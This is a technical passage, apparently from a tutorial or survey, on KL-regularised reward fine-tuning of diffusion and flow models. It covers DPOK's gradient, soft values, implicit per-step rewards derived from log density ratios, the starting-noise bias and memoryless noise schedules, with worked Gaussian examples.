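Many methods for flow models simply penalise ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², the squared difference between the tuned and reference velocities. As Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out, this is the path KL only if each time has the right weight. The weight follows from the stochastic sampler in the previous section, with noise strength g_t = a √(t / (1 − t)). Replacing the score with its formula in terms of velocity gives,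 for a step of length Δ,

D_t = (Δ/2) (1/a + a/2)² ((1 − t)/t) ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The factor (1 − t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1, near the finished image, and 1/9 at t = 0.9, near pure noise. The same change in velocity therefore adds 81 times as much to the penalty at t = 0.1, late in sampling, as it does at t = 0.9. An unweighted penalty adds the same amount at both times.

The path KL also depends on the sampler. The factor containing a in the formula is about 3.2 at a = 0.7 and 101 at a = 0.1, so this reduction in sampling noise makes the path KL about 32 times larger for the same change to the network. As a approaches zero, the sampler becomes deterministic and the path KL grows without bound. The factor is smallest at a = √2, the memoryless setting.

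Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty but add a second one that acts on the finished samples. One version gives each sample the extra reward

E_{x′ ~ p_θ}[‖x − x′‖^b] − E_{y ~ p_ref}[‖x − y‖^b], with 0 < b < 2

The first term favours samples that differ from the tuned model's other samples, and the second discourages samples far from the reference model's. When tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium first reached a GenEval score of 0.96, their diversity on a perceptual measure was 0.196 with the extra penalty and 0.174 with the velocity penalty alone. The original model scored 0.302, so the extra penalty recovered only about a sixth of the diversity lost with the velocity penalty alone.

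### DPOK's algorithm

DPOK starts with a copy of the reference model and repeats four steps:

1. Generate trajectories for a batch of prompts with the current model and keep every x_t.
2. Score the finished images.
3. Run the reference network on the stored x_t and compute each D_t.
4. Update the weights to lower the reward loss and the KL penalty together.

The gradient for the last step, averaged over trajectories, is

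−r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) + β Σ_t ∇D_t(x_t)

The first part is the REINFORCE gradient from the previous section, with its sign reversed because this is a loss. The second part pulls each predicted mean back towards the reference model's. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that together they are the gradient of a weighted squared loss. In DPOK's notation, each update moves μ_θ towards the target

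μ_ref + (r/β) (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)

which is the reference mean plus a multiple of the noise that the sampler happened to add. With β = 0.001 and a reward of 1, that multiple is 1,000. The target for any single step is therefore mostly noise, and only the average over many samples is informative.

To reduce this noise, Fan and colleagues also tried subtracting a learned estimate of the expected reward given x_t. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51. They reused each batch for five updates, with importance sampling and the same clip range as DDPO, and trained only a small set of added weights.

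#### The missing term

The path KL depends on the weights in two ways. Changing the weights changes D_t at a given x_t, and it also changes which x_t the model visits. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇(path KL) = Σ_t E[∇D_t(x_t)] + Σ_t E[D_t(x_t) Σ_{s > t} ∇log p_θ(x_{s−1} | x_s, c)]

Since t counts down, the steps with s > t come before x_t. The second term makes a step less likely if it leads to noisy images where the tuned model later departs far from the reference. DPOK drops this term to save computation, and Fan and colleagues found that the first term alone worked well. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) also drops it, for a model that generates crystal structures, and reports the same result.

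The missing term is zero when D_t is the same at every x_t, as in the two-step chain. Otherwise, the update without it is not the gradient of the stated objective, because each step's update includes the reward that results from later steps but leaves out the KL those steps add. Training then overvalues noisy images that lead to a high reward only if later steps depart far from the reference, and even a perfectly flexible model would generally converge to a distribution other than the tilted one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies the same omission in language-model training, where a token affects both its own KL and the KL of the tokens after it.

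### Putting the penalty in the loss or in the reward

DPOK adds the KL to the loss and differentiates it. The alternative is to subtract the KL from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, like the image's score. The effect depends on which estimate of the KL the code uses. The estimate can be D_t, the exact KL of a Gaussian step, or the log ratio of the step the model took, log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − log p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t), which has the right average but varies from sample to sample.

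| Estimate, summed over the trajectory | Differentiated in the loss | Fixed number in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled log ratio | zero on average, so no penalty | the full gradient |
| Exact KL of each step, D_t | the term that DPOK keeps | the term that DPOK drops |

The zero in the table arises because the reference model has no trainable weights, so differentiating the log ratio leaves only ∇log p_θ, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of language models, concludes that this version of the penalty should in principle behave like training with no penalty, apart from added noise. The exact KL avoids that failure, but its full gradient requires both entries in its row of the table.

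*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* describes a version called Soft PPO, in which the reward for each step includes only that step's D_t. If the code treats D_t as a constant, the penalty has no effect on the average update, because D_t depends only on x_t and so acts as a baseline. The published formula differentiates D_t, so the first update on each batch matches DPOK's in expectation.

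A flawed penalty gradient is hard to notice when tested alone. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a common estimate that returns a language model to the reference when used by itself, but leads to the wrong policy when combined with a reward. The same is true of DPOK's gradient, which, without a reward, is zero once the two models agree.

*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two placements on a text-to-speech diffusion model. The reward was a predicted speech-quality rating from 1 to 5, and a second predictor provided a held-out reward.

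| | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| KL in the loss (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| KL in the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 |

The loss version did slightly better on both measures, but this is only weak evidence that it is the better choice. Both versions used a KL weight of 1, which doesn't guarantee that the penalty was equally strong in each, and the held-out scores barely differ from the original model's. The reward version also used DPOK's upper bound instead of sampled log ratios, so it may have included only part of the gradient.

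Choosing β in advance is also difficult, because the same value allows very different amounts of drift depending on the reward. Dong and colleagues instead set a budget for the path KL and adjust its weight throughout training. In their experiments, an ordinary KL penalty in the loss let the divergence go far past its target when rewards were strong, while building the adjustable weight into the sampling process kept it close to the target.

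### Penalties on a fixed set of images

DPOK computes its online KL penalty on new images from the current model. Fan and colleagues also tested two penalties for supervised tuning. This tuning is a form of reward-weighted regression that uses a fixed set of images from the reference model and the plain reward as the weight. Both penalties start from the KL in the opposite order, D_KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), which penalises the tuned model for becoming less likely to produce images that the reference produces. The online penalty instead discourages images that the reference rarely produces. The supervised penalties also don't measure the divergence on any new kinds of images that the tuned model begins to make.

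Let f_θ(x_t) be the clean image that the model predicts from x_t. The simpler penalty, KL-D, adds a constant γ to every reward:

(r + γ) ‖x_0 − f_θ(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

Adding γ to the reward makes the weights more even, so training stays closer to imitating the reference model. With exact likelihoods, the optimal distribution would be proportional to p_ref(x_0) (r(x_0) + γ), a much gentler reweighting than the exponential one. With γ = 2, raising an image's reward from 0.5 to 1.5 makes it only 1.4 times as probable relative to other images. Fan and colleagues found that training could fail with negative weights, so they set these to zero.

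The other penalty, KL-O, leaves the reward weights alone and compares the two models' outputs:

(r ‖x_0 − f_θ(x_t)‖² + γ ‖f_ref(x_t) − f_θ(x_t)‖²) / (2σ_t²)

The published derivation of KL-O as an upper bound applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, for which it does not hold in general. The derivation works if f_ref(x_t) is exactly the average of the clean images that could have produced x_t, because the cross term then averages to zero. In that case, the two penalties also have the same expected gradient, but KL-O's is less noisy because it uses the average instead of one random image. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, KL-O prevented over-saturated colours better than KL-D, but at large γ it greatly reduced the ImageReward score.

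## How do two diffusion models define a reward for each denoising step?

The tilted distribution gives the optimal probability for each finished image, but a diffusion model builds that image in T steps, and the path KL includes a penalty for each one. The KL-regularised objective can be solved one step at a time, working backwards from the finished image. In the solution, the log density ratio between the fine-tuned and original models at each step is the difference between two values, one for the noisy image before the step and one for the image after it. Anyone with both models can therefore use this ratio to calculate a reward for the step, called its implicit reward, without access to the original reward function.

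The derivation assumes that the tuned model, p*, exactly maximises the reward minus β times the path KL, and that tuning doesn't change the distribution of the starting noise x_T. The formulas below omit the prompt for brevity.

### The value of a noisy image

The soft value V_t(x_t) measures how promising a noisy image is. For a finished image it is simply the reward, and the value at each noisier level comes from the level below:

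V_0(x_0) = r(x_0)

V_t(x_t) = β log E_ref[exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) / β) | x_t]

The expectation runs over the steps that the reference model might take from x_t. Substituting the formula for V_{t−1} into the one for V_t cancels a logarithm against an exponential. Repeating this down to the finished image leaves

V_t(x_t) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x_0) / β) | x_t]

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) derives both forms. The second form suggests a direct way to estimate V_t(x_t), by having the reference model finish the same noisy image many times, averaging exp(r/β) over the results, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. This takes a lot of compute.

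The soft value is higher than the expected reward whenever the reward is uncertain. Suppose the reference model always turns noisy image A into a picture with reward 1, but turns noisy image B into a picture with reward 0 or 2, with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, but B has a higher soft value.

| β | Soft value of A | Soft value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 |
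| 0.1 | 1 | 1.93 |

The soft value is close to the expected reward when β is large. As β shrinks, it approaches the best reward the reference model can reach from that point, because a weak penalty lets the tuned model steer almost every sample from B towards the better outcome.

*Reward Score Matching* notes that many practical tuning methods estimate the expected reward, or "hard" value, and apply the KL penalty separately at each step. A fully soft method would also subtract the later steps' KL penalties from the reward. DPOK drops the part of the gradient that comes from these later penalties.

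*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) considers the special case where β = 1 and the reward r is a classifier's log-probability that the finished image belongs to a certain class. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the soft value V_t(x_t) is the log-probability that the reference model will turn x_t into an image of that class.

Exact soft values are rarely available for large models, so a common shortcut is to guess the clean image from x_t in a single step and use the reward of that guess instead, as *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) does. When Jain and colleagues tested such guesses on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, they were fairly accurate near the end of sampling but essentially random at high noise levels.

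### Solving for the best step

At the last step, the model has reached x_1 and must choose a distribution p for x_0. The best choice maximises

E_{x_0 ~ p}[r(x_0)] − β D_KL(p ‖ p_ref(x_0 | x_1))

This is the same problem as in the previous section, with the reference model's last step in place of its distribution over all finished images. The solution again multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and normalises. The maximum is V_1(x_1), which is β times the logarithm of the normalising constant, so the soft value of x_1 is the highest expected reward, net of the KL penalty, that any tuned model can achieve from x_1.

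At the step before, the model chooses x_1 from x_2. Once it reaches x_1, it can expect V_1(x_1) from the rest of the trajectory, so V_1 takes the place of the reward and the same argument applies. Working back to x_T gives the optimal step at every noise level:

p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp((V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t)) / β)

Dividing by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the implicit reward of the step, u_t:

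u_t = β log [p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t)] = V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t)

Uehara and colleagues reach the same result in the opposite order. They define the soft value as the optimal model's expected reward minus its remaining KL penalties, and then derive the recursion.

*Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that applies during training. For a KL penalty, its policy gradient multiplies each step's ∇log p_θ by the "soft advantage".

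V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t) − β log [p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

The values here are the current model's expected reward minus its remaining KL penalties. The soft advantage averages to zero over the current model's steps from any x_t. At the optimum it is zero for each step, which gives the formula for u_t again.

### What a step reward measures

V_t(x_t) is the value of the noisy image before the step, and V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) is its value afterwards, so the implicit reward is the change in value. In the classifier example, a step that doubles the probability of reaching the desired class has a reward of log 2, about 0.69. In the earlier example of an excellent layout and a ruined face, the early steps get positive rewards and the late one gets a negative reward, instead of all getting the same advantage.

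To get a positive reward, a step has to do better than the reference model's average, because V_t already allows for lucky samples and for steering towards high reward. The average implicit reward over the optimal model's steps from x_t is β times the KL divergence of the optimal model's step distribution from the reference model's, so it is never negative. Over the reference model's steps, the average is −β times the KL divergence in the opposite order, so it is never positive.

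Adding up the rewards along a trajectory cancels all the intermediate values:

Σ_t u_t = [V_0(x_0) − V_1(x_1)] + [V_1(x_1) − V_2(x_2)] + ... + [V_{T−1}(x_{T−1}) − V_T(x_T)] = r(x_0) − V_T(x_T)

The step rewards add up to the reward of the finished image, r(x_0), minus the value of the noise it started from, V_T(x_T). *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent formula in continuous time. It also describes an extreme case in which the sampler adds no noise. The starting noise then determines the finished image, so V_T(x_T) equals r(x_0). Every step reward is zero, and the best tuned model is identical to the reference.

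### Calculating the reward from two networks

For Gaussian steps with the same variance, the implicit reward of a tuned model p_θ is

u_t = β (‖x_{t−1} − μ_ref‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ_t²)

Here μ_ref and μ_θ are the means that the two networks predict from the same x_t. The reward is positive if the sampled x_{t−1} is closer to the tuned model's prediction and negative if it is closer to the reference model's. Expanding the squares gives an equivalent form:

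u_t = β (x_{t−1} − (μ_ref + μ_θ)/2) · (μ_θ − μ_ref) / σ_t²

This measures how far the sample lies beyond the midpoint of the two predictions, in the direction from the reference model's prediction to the tuned model's. Scoring a stored trajectory takes one run of each network per step. The squared distances must be summed over all the numbers in the compressed image, whereas Lin and colleagues' code averages them.

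The formula also shows a limit of Gaussian steps. For a given x_t, u_t is linear in x_{t−1}, whereas the true value V_{t−1} may be curved. The optimal step is exactly Gaussian with the reference model's variance only if V_{t−1} is linear. Its mean is then

μ* = μ_ref + (σ_t² / β) ∇V_{t−1}

This approximation is good for small steps because V_{t−1} is nearly linear over the region a step can reach. Jain and colleagues describe it as the basis of methods that guide sampling with gradients.

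#### Training on the relation directly

If the log ratios of an optimal model reproduce the reward, a developer can also train a model until its log ratios do the same. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates pairs of images for the same prompt and sums each image's log ratios over its trajectory. It then trains the model so that the difference between the two sums matches the difference in reward divided by β. This replaces the policy gradient with a squared-error regression.

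The derivation treats the amount subtracted from the reward as a constant for each prompt, so it cancels between the two images. But the model does not tune its starting noise, so this amount is V_T(x_T), which depends on that noise. It cancels exactly only if both images start from noise with the same value of V_T.

In practice, training Stable Diffusion v1.4 with PRDP on 45 prompts still raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.2855 to 0.3471, compared with 0.3398 for DDPO. With more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP trained stably and DDPO failed. However, the regression alone was not enough, because the images soon turned into meaningless noise in a small-scale test without clipping.

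Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, apply a similar idea to individual steps. They construct a reward for each noisy image and minimise the variance of

log [p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)] + r(x_{t−1}) / β

At the optimum this quantity is constant, so its variance is zero. On fresh samples from the current model, the gradient of half this variance provably equals the gradient of the KL divergence from the model's step to the tilted step. For the same step reward, regression and KL-regularised reinforcement learning therefore give the same expected update on fresh samples and can differ only on older ones.

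On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the better of the two versions reached an HPSv2 score of 0.282, against 0.268 for GRPO and 0.237 for the original model. But it also reduced diversity more. On a perceptual measure, diversity fell from 0.439 for the original model to 0.292, compared with 0.322 for GRPO.

### A two-step example

Let β = 1 and suppose that every trajectory starts from the same point, x_2 = 0. The reference model takes two steps:

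x_1 ~ N(0, 1), then x_0 | x_1 ~ N(x_1, 1)

The reward is the final number itself, r(x_0) = x_0. For a Gaussian variable X with mean m and variance s², log E[exp(X)] = m + s²/2. Applying this twice gives the soft values:

V_1(x_1) = log E_ref[exp(x_0) | x_1] = x_1 + 1/2

V_2 = log E_ref[exp(x_1 + 1/2)] = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

Both values are linear, so the optimal steps are Gaussian. Tuning raises each step's mean by 1, giving x_1 ~ N(1, 1) and x_0 | x_1 ~ N(x_1 + 1, 1).

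On the path x_1 = 1.5, x_0 = 2, the first step has a reward of V_1(1.5) − V_2 = 2 − 1 = 1, and the second has a reward of r(2) − V_1(1.5) = 2 − 2 = 0. The total is 1, which is the final reward of 2 minus the starting value of 1.

The squared distances give the same answers. In the first step, the reference mean is 0 and the tuned mean is 1, so the reward is (1.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 1. In the second, the means are 1.5 and 2.5, and the sample at 2 is halfway between them, so the reward is 0. The increase from 1.5 to 2 adds no reward because the value of x_1 was already 2.

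| x_1 | x_0 | Reward for first step | Reward for second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The first three paths end at the same place, so they have the same total reward, but they divide it differently between the steps. In the last path, the first step is good and keeps its full reward, so the poor result lowers only the second step's reward.

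Step rewards also depend on β. With β = 0.1, the soft values become V_1 = x_1 + 5 and V_2 = 10, because a weaker penalty lets the model reach much higher rewards. The step rewards for the path through 1.5 to 2 are then −3.5 and −4.5. The path's final reward is still 2, but the optimal model's average final reward is now 20.

### The ratio at a single noise level

A second kind of implicit reward applies to a noisy image instead of a step. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, define it as

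m_t(x_t) = β log [p_{θ,t}(x_t) / p_{ref,t}(x_t)]

Here p_{θ,t} and p_{ref,t} are marginal densities, which measure how often each model's trajectories pass through x_t at noise level t. The step reward u_t compares the models' next moves from a given x_t. The marginal reward m_t compares how likely the models are to reach x_t by any route.

#### When the marginal reward equals the soft value

For the optimal model, multiplying the ratios of the steps from x_T down to x_t gives exp((V_t(x_t) − V_T(x_T)) / β). Averaging over all the reference trajectories that pass through x_t then gives the marginal ratio:

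p*_t(x_t) / p_{ref,t}(x_t) = exp(V_t(x_t) / β) × E_ref[exp(−V_T(x_T) / β) | x_t]

The marginal reward therefore equals V_t(x_t) plus a constant only if the last factor is the same for every x_t. This happens if all starting points have the same value, as in the two-step example, which has only one starting point. It also happens with a memoryless sampler, whose finished images do not depend on the starting noise.

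The alternative is to tune the starting noise as well, by giving it a density proportional to p_ref(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β). The extra factor cancels the unwanted V_T(x_T), leaving

m_t(x_t) = V_t(x_t) − β log Z

where Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Uehara and colleagues prove this and note that the constant is the same at every noise level. The step reward is then the difference between two marginal rewards, u_t = m_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − m_t(x_t).

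Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, prove the same relation from the forward process. They take clean images from the tilted distribution, add noise in the usual way and apply Bayes' rule. The density of the resulting noisy images, relative to noised images from the original distribution, is

E[exp(r(x_0) / β) | x_t] / Z

The numerator is exp(V_t(x_t)/β). This argument holds only if the tuned model's noisy images have the same distribution as noised versions of its finished images. The starting noise should then also follow a slightly tilted distribution, but for common noise schedules that distribution approaches a standard Gaussian exponentially fast as the forward process gets longer.

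Suppose the two-step example starts from x_2 ~ N(0, 1) instead of x_2 = 0, with x_1 | x_2 ~ N(x_2, 1). The value V_1 = x_1 + 1/2 is unchanged, but V_2 becomes x_2 + 1, so it now depends on the starting noise.

| Starting noise | Optimal distribution of x_1 | Marginal reward m_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | N(1, 2) | x_1/2 − 1/4 |
| Tuned | N(2, 2) | x_1 − 1 |

With tuned starting noise, the marginal reward is V_1 − 3/2, which matches the formula. If the starting noise is not tuned, the marginal reward rises only half as fast as V_1, because on average half of a high x_1 comes from a high x_2, and tuning could not make a high x_2 more likely. The step rewards equal V_{t−1} − V_t in both cases.

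#### The gradient is a difference of scores

Marginal densities are integrals over trajectories, so m_t is impractical to calculate directly. Its gradient is much easier. Differentiating the definition gives

∇m_t(x_t) = β (∇log p_{θ,t}(x_t) − ∇log p_{ref,t}(x_t))

which is β times the tuned model's score minus the reference model's. Jin and colleagues use this difference to steer sampling. For networks that predict noise, it equals β(ε_ref − ε_θ)/b_t, and for the flow models described earlier it equals β(1 − t)(v_ref − v_θ)/t. Either form takes one run of each network, provided that each network's output matches the true score of its own model's noisy images.

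If m_t and V_t differ only by a constant, this is also the gradient of the soft value. It gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise the soft value fastest, but not the soft value itself. In the original two-step example, the scores at x_1 are −(x_1 − 1) for the tuned model and −x_1 for the reference. Their difference is 1, which matches the slope of V_1.

### What DPOK means by an "implicit reward"

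Fan and colleagues also use the term "implicit reward" for DPOK's KL penalty, which acts like an additional reward for staying close to the reference model. The developer chooses that reward before training, whereas the implicit reward in this section is calculated after training by comparing the tuned model with the reference.

Averaged over the optimal model's own steps, the log-ratio reward is β times the KL divergence, while DPOK's implicit reward is −β times the KL divergence. In the two-step example, each step's KL divergence is 1/2, so the log-ratio rewards add up to 1 on average and DPOK's implicit rewards add up to −1. The optimal model's expected reward is 2, and adding DPOK's −1 gives 1, which is the starting value V_2.

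## When does the log density ratio equal the reward that was trained on?

Any two diffusion models with the same step variances have a log density ratio, whether or not anyone trained one of them on a reward. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026), for example, describes a way of tuning a model on new data with no reward. If q is the distribution of the new data and b is the weight that keeps the model near the reference, the optimum is the same as for tuning with β = 1 on the reward

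r(x) = log[q(x) / p_ref(x)] / (1 + b)

In the same way, every tuned model is the optimum for some reward, because β times its own log ratio always qualifies. The log ratio matches the reward that the developer actually used only under these conditions:

- Training reached the optimum of its objective.
- The objective included the KL penalty, and we know β.
- Both models use the sampler and step variances from training.
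- The reference model has a realistic chance of producing the samples.
- Guidance enters both models as it did in training.
- For ratios of marginal densities, the finished image does not depend on the starting noise, or tuning also changed the distribution of that noise.

### Stopping early, or training without a penalty

A tuned model's objective falls short of its maximum by β D_KL(p_θ ‖ p*), an identity that also appears in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026). The same quantity measures the error in the recovered reward. For a finished image,

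β log(p_θ / p_ref) = r − β log Z + β log(p_θ / p*)

The last term is the error, and its average over the tuned model's samples is exactly how far the model's objective falls below its maximum. The log ratio of an imperfect model therefore overestimates the reward of that model's samples on average.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the reference is N(0, 1), the reward is r(x) = x and β = 1, so the optimum is N(1, 1). If training stops halfway, at N(0.5, 1), the log ratio is x/2 − 1/8, which rises half as fast as the reward. But N(0.5, 1) is also the exact optimum for β = 2, where multiplying the log ratio by 2 recovers the correct slope. We cannot tell from the two models alone whether training stopped early or used a stronger penalty, so β has to come from the training records.

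Without a KL penalty, as in DDPO, there is no β. Training in this example would increase the mean indefinitely. If training stops when the mean is m, the log ratio is mx − m²/2, so its slope depends on how long training ran. The log ratio still ranks samples correctly here, but only because the reward is linear. A flexible model trained without a penalty concentrates on the best images it can find, and the log ratio then separates those images from the rest but doesn't distinguish mediocre images from terrible ones.

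Some training methods make the effective β differ from the stated one. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation s of the rewards for that prompt. With large groups and a KL penalty, the optimum is then tilted as if the penalty weight were βs. If β is 0.04, a prompt with s = 0.1 has an effective weight of 0.004, while one with s = 0.5 has 0.02. The same difference in reward changes the log ratio five times as much for the first prompt. Averaging the log ratio over the numbers in an image can change the effective weight far more. DPOK's missing gradient term is harder to correct for, because it generally leads to a distribution that no choice of β would produce.

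### Mismatched models and unlikely samples

The earlier formula for a step's implicit reward assumes that both models have the same step variance. If the variances differ, the log ratio also includes a term unrelated to the reward. Suppose the two models make identical predictions for Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent values, but the tuned model's step noise has a standard deviation 1% smaller. The log ratio then averages about 1.6 per step on the tuned model's samples, or 82 over 50 steps.

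The log ratio depends on the sampler, even when both models use the same one. The average total log ratio over the tuned model's trajectories equals the path KL, which depends on the amount of sampling noise. The ratio therefore has the right scale only with the sampler used in training.

Guidance can create an apparent reward out of nothing. Suppose tuning changed no weights, but we apply a guidance weight of 5 to the tuned model and none to the reference. Their scores then differ by

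4 × (prompted score − unprompted score)

By Bayes' rule, this is four times the gradient of log p(c | x_t), the log-probability of the prompt given the noisy image, so the log ratio would look like a reward for matching the prompt. Leaving guidance out of both models can also cause errors. If training used a guidance weight of 5 and changed only the prompted prediction, the unguided scores differ by a fifth as much as the guided ones.

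The reference model also needs to be reliable on the samples being scored. A Gaussian step never has zero density, so the formula always returns a number, but that number depends on the reference network's prediction for a noisy image that may have been very rare in its training. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, prove that a flow model can have an arbitrarily small training error and still generate bad samples. Small early errors can lead to noisy images that were rare in training, where the model's predictions may be badly wrong. If tuning has moved the model far from the reference, the log ratio depends on the reference network's predictions for such images.

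### What the ratio leaves undetermined

Even if every condition holds, β times the log ratio for a finished image equals r(x_0, c) − β log Z(c), and β log Z(c) differs between prompts. Suppose every image for prompt A has a reward of 0.9 and every image for prompt B has a reward of 0.1. Tuning can't raise the reward for either prompt, so the log ratio is zero for both, even though A's images have the higher reward. More samples would not help estimate Z(c) from the ratio, because the average of p*/p_ref under the reference model is always 1, whatever Z(c) is.

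For a trajectory, the missing term is V_T(x_T, c), which depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt. Two trajectories that end at the same image can therefore have different total log ratios.

The division of the reward between steps is also ambiguous. Choose any function Φ_t(x_t) of the noisy image, with Φ_0 = 0, and replace each step's reward with

u_t + Φ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − Φ_t(x_t)

Adding up the steps cancels every Φ except Φ_T(x_T). Tuning cannot affect that term because it does not choose the starting noise, so the new step rewards have the same optimal model as the old ones. In the earlier two-step example, these rewards for the path from 0 to 1.5 to 2 all lead to the same tuned model:

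| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only for the finished sample | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for each increase in x | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Log density ratio (β = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The log ratio always divides the reward into per-step terms u_t for which the reference model's average of exp(u_t/β) is 1 at every x_t, because the tuned model's step probabilities add up to 1. So we can't tell from it whether the developer rewarded the finished image or the individual steps.

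### The starting-noise bias

When tuning leaves the distribution of x_T unchanged, the earlier formula for the marginal ratio gives, for finished images,

p*(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) exp(r(x_0) / β) × E_ref[exp(−V_T(x_T) / β) | x_0]

This would be proportional to the tilted distribution without the last factor, which reduces the probability of images that tend to come from promising starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. Each starting point keeps its original share of the samples, so the model can improve what follows from a poor starting point but cannot start from it less often.

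A one-step example shows how large the effect can be. Let

x_1 ~ N(0, 1), and x_0 | x_1 ~ N(ρx_1, 1 − ρ²)

so that finished samples follow N(0, 1) and have correlation ρ with the starting noise. With r(x_0) = x_0 and β = 1, the tilted distribution is N(1, 1). The value of a starting point is V_1(x_1) = ρx_1 + (1 − ρ²)/2, and the optimal step is

x_0 | x_1 ~ N(ρx_1 + 1 − ρ², 1 − ρ²)

The tuned samples therefore follow N(1 − ρ², 1). At ρ = 0.8, their mean is 0.36 instead of 1. The mean would be 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.10 at ρ = 0.95.

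The model can produce N(1, 1) by adding 1 to the mean of its step, but the path KL penalty outweighs the reward. A shift of δ has a path KL of δ²/(2(1 − ρ²)), so at ρ = 0.8 a shift of 1 adds a penalty of 1.39 for a reward of only 1. The marginal KL of the same change is 0.5. The path KL is larger because it measures the shift relative to only the noise added after x_1, and the less of that noise there is, the larger the penalty for a given shift.

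The two kinds of implicit reward now differ. At ρ = 0.8, the step's log ratio is x_0 − 0.8x_1 − 0.18, which has the correct slope in x_0 for a fixed starting point x_1. The log ratio of the finished samples' densities is about 0.36x_0 − 0.06, so it understates every difference in reward by 64%.

For rewards that peak at a target value, the bias also leaves the samples too spread out. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives an exact formula for Gaussian data and the reward −‖x − a‖², where a is the target. With unit variance, β = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the mean moves 42% of the way to the target instead of 67%, and the variance is 0.43 instead of 0.33. The paper is about steering a model during sampling, but the formula also describes the optimal tuned model. In that setting, the bias partly offsets the error from a common approximation, which pushes samples too far towards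 high reward.

#### Tuning the starting noise

One remedy is to tune the starting noise as well, as *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) does in its theoretical treatment. In the example with ρ = 0.8, the starting noise should follow N(0.8, 1). The finished samples then have the correct mean, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.

*Time-Reversed BSDEs for Accurate Gradient Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tries this on a one-dimensional model with two peaks, by learning the mean and variance of a Gaussian starting distribution. A Gaussian is enough only if V_T is quadratic, which is unlikely for images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that, in general, this remedy requires a second model to generate the starting noise.

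### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead make the finished image independent of the starting noise. The reference model's average of exp(r/β) is then the same from every starting point, so V_T is a constant and the unwanted factor disappears. For the flow models described earlier, with t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), their schedule is

g_t = √(2t / (1 − t))

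which corresponds to a = √2. The noise strength is infinite at t = 1, which erases all trace of the starting point, and falls to zero at t = 0. For standard diffusion models, the original stochastic sampler already has this property when the steps are very small, but DDIM without added noise does not. In a one-dimensional test, tuning with constant noise strength gave the wrong distribution, while the memoryless schedule gave the tilted one.

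*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that multiplying the variance g_t² by any constant above 0 and up to 1 still makes the image independent of the starting noise. In theory, then, even Flow-GRPO's setting of a = 0.7 is memoryless. However, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only a = √2 lets the tuned model use any sampler afterwards and still produce the tilted distribution.

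#### What it costs

Independence from the start relies on very large noise in the first moments of sampling, and no practical sampler can add infinite noise. Suppose a sampler adds none until t = 0.95 and then follows the schedule exactly. For data from N(0, 1), Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas imply a correlation of about 0.053^(a²/2) between start and finish. With r(x_0) = x_0 and β = 1, the results are:

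| a | Correlation with starting noise | Mean of tuned samples |
|---|---|---|
| √2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

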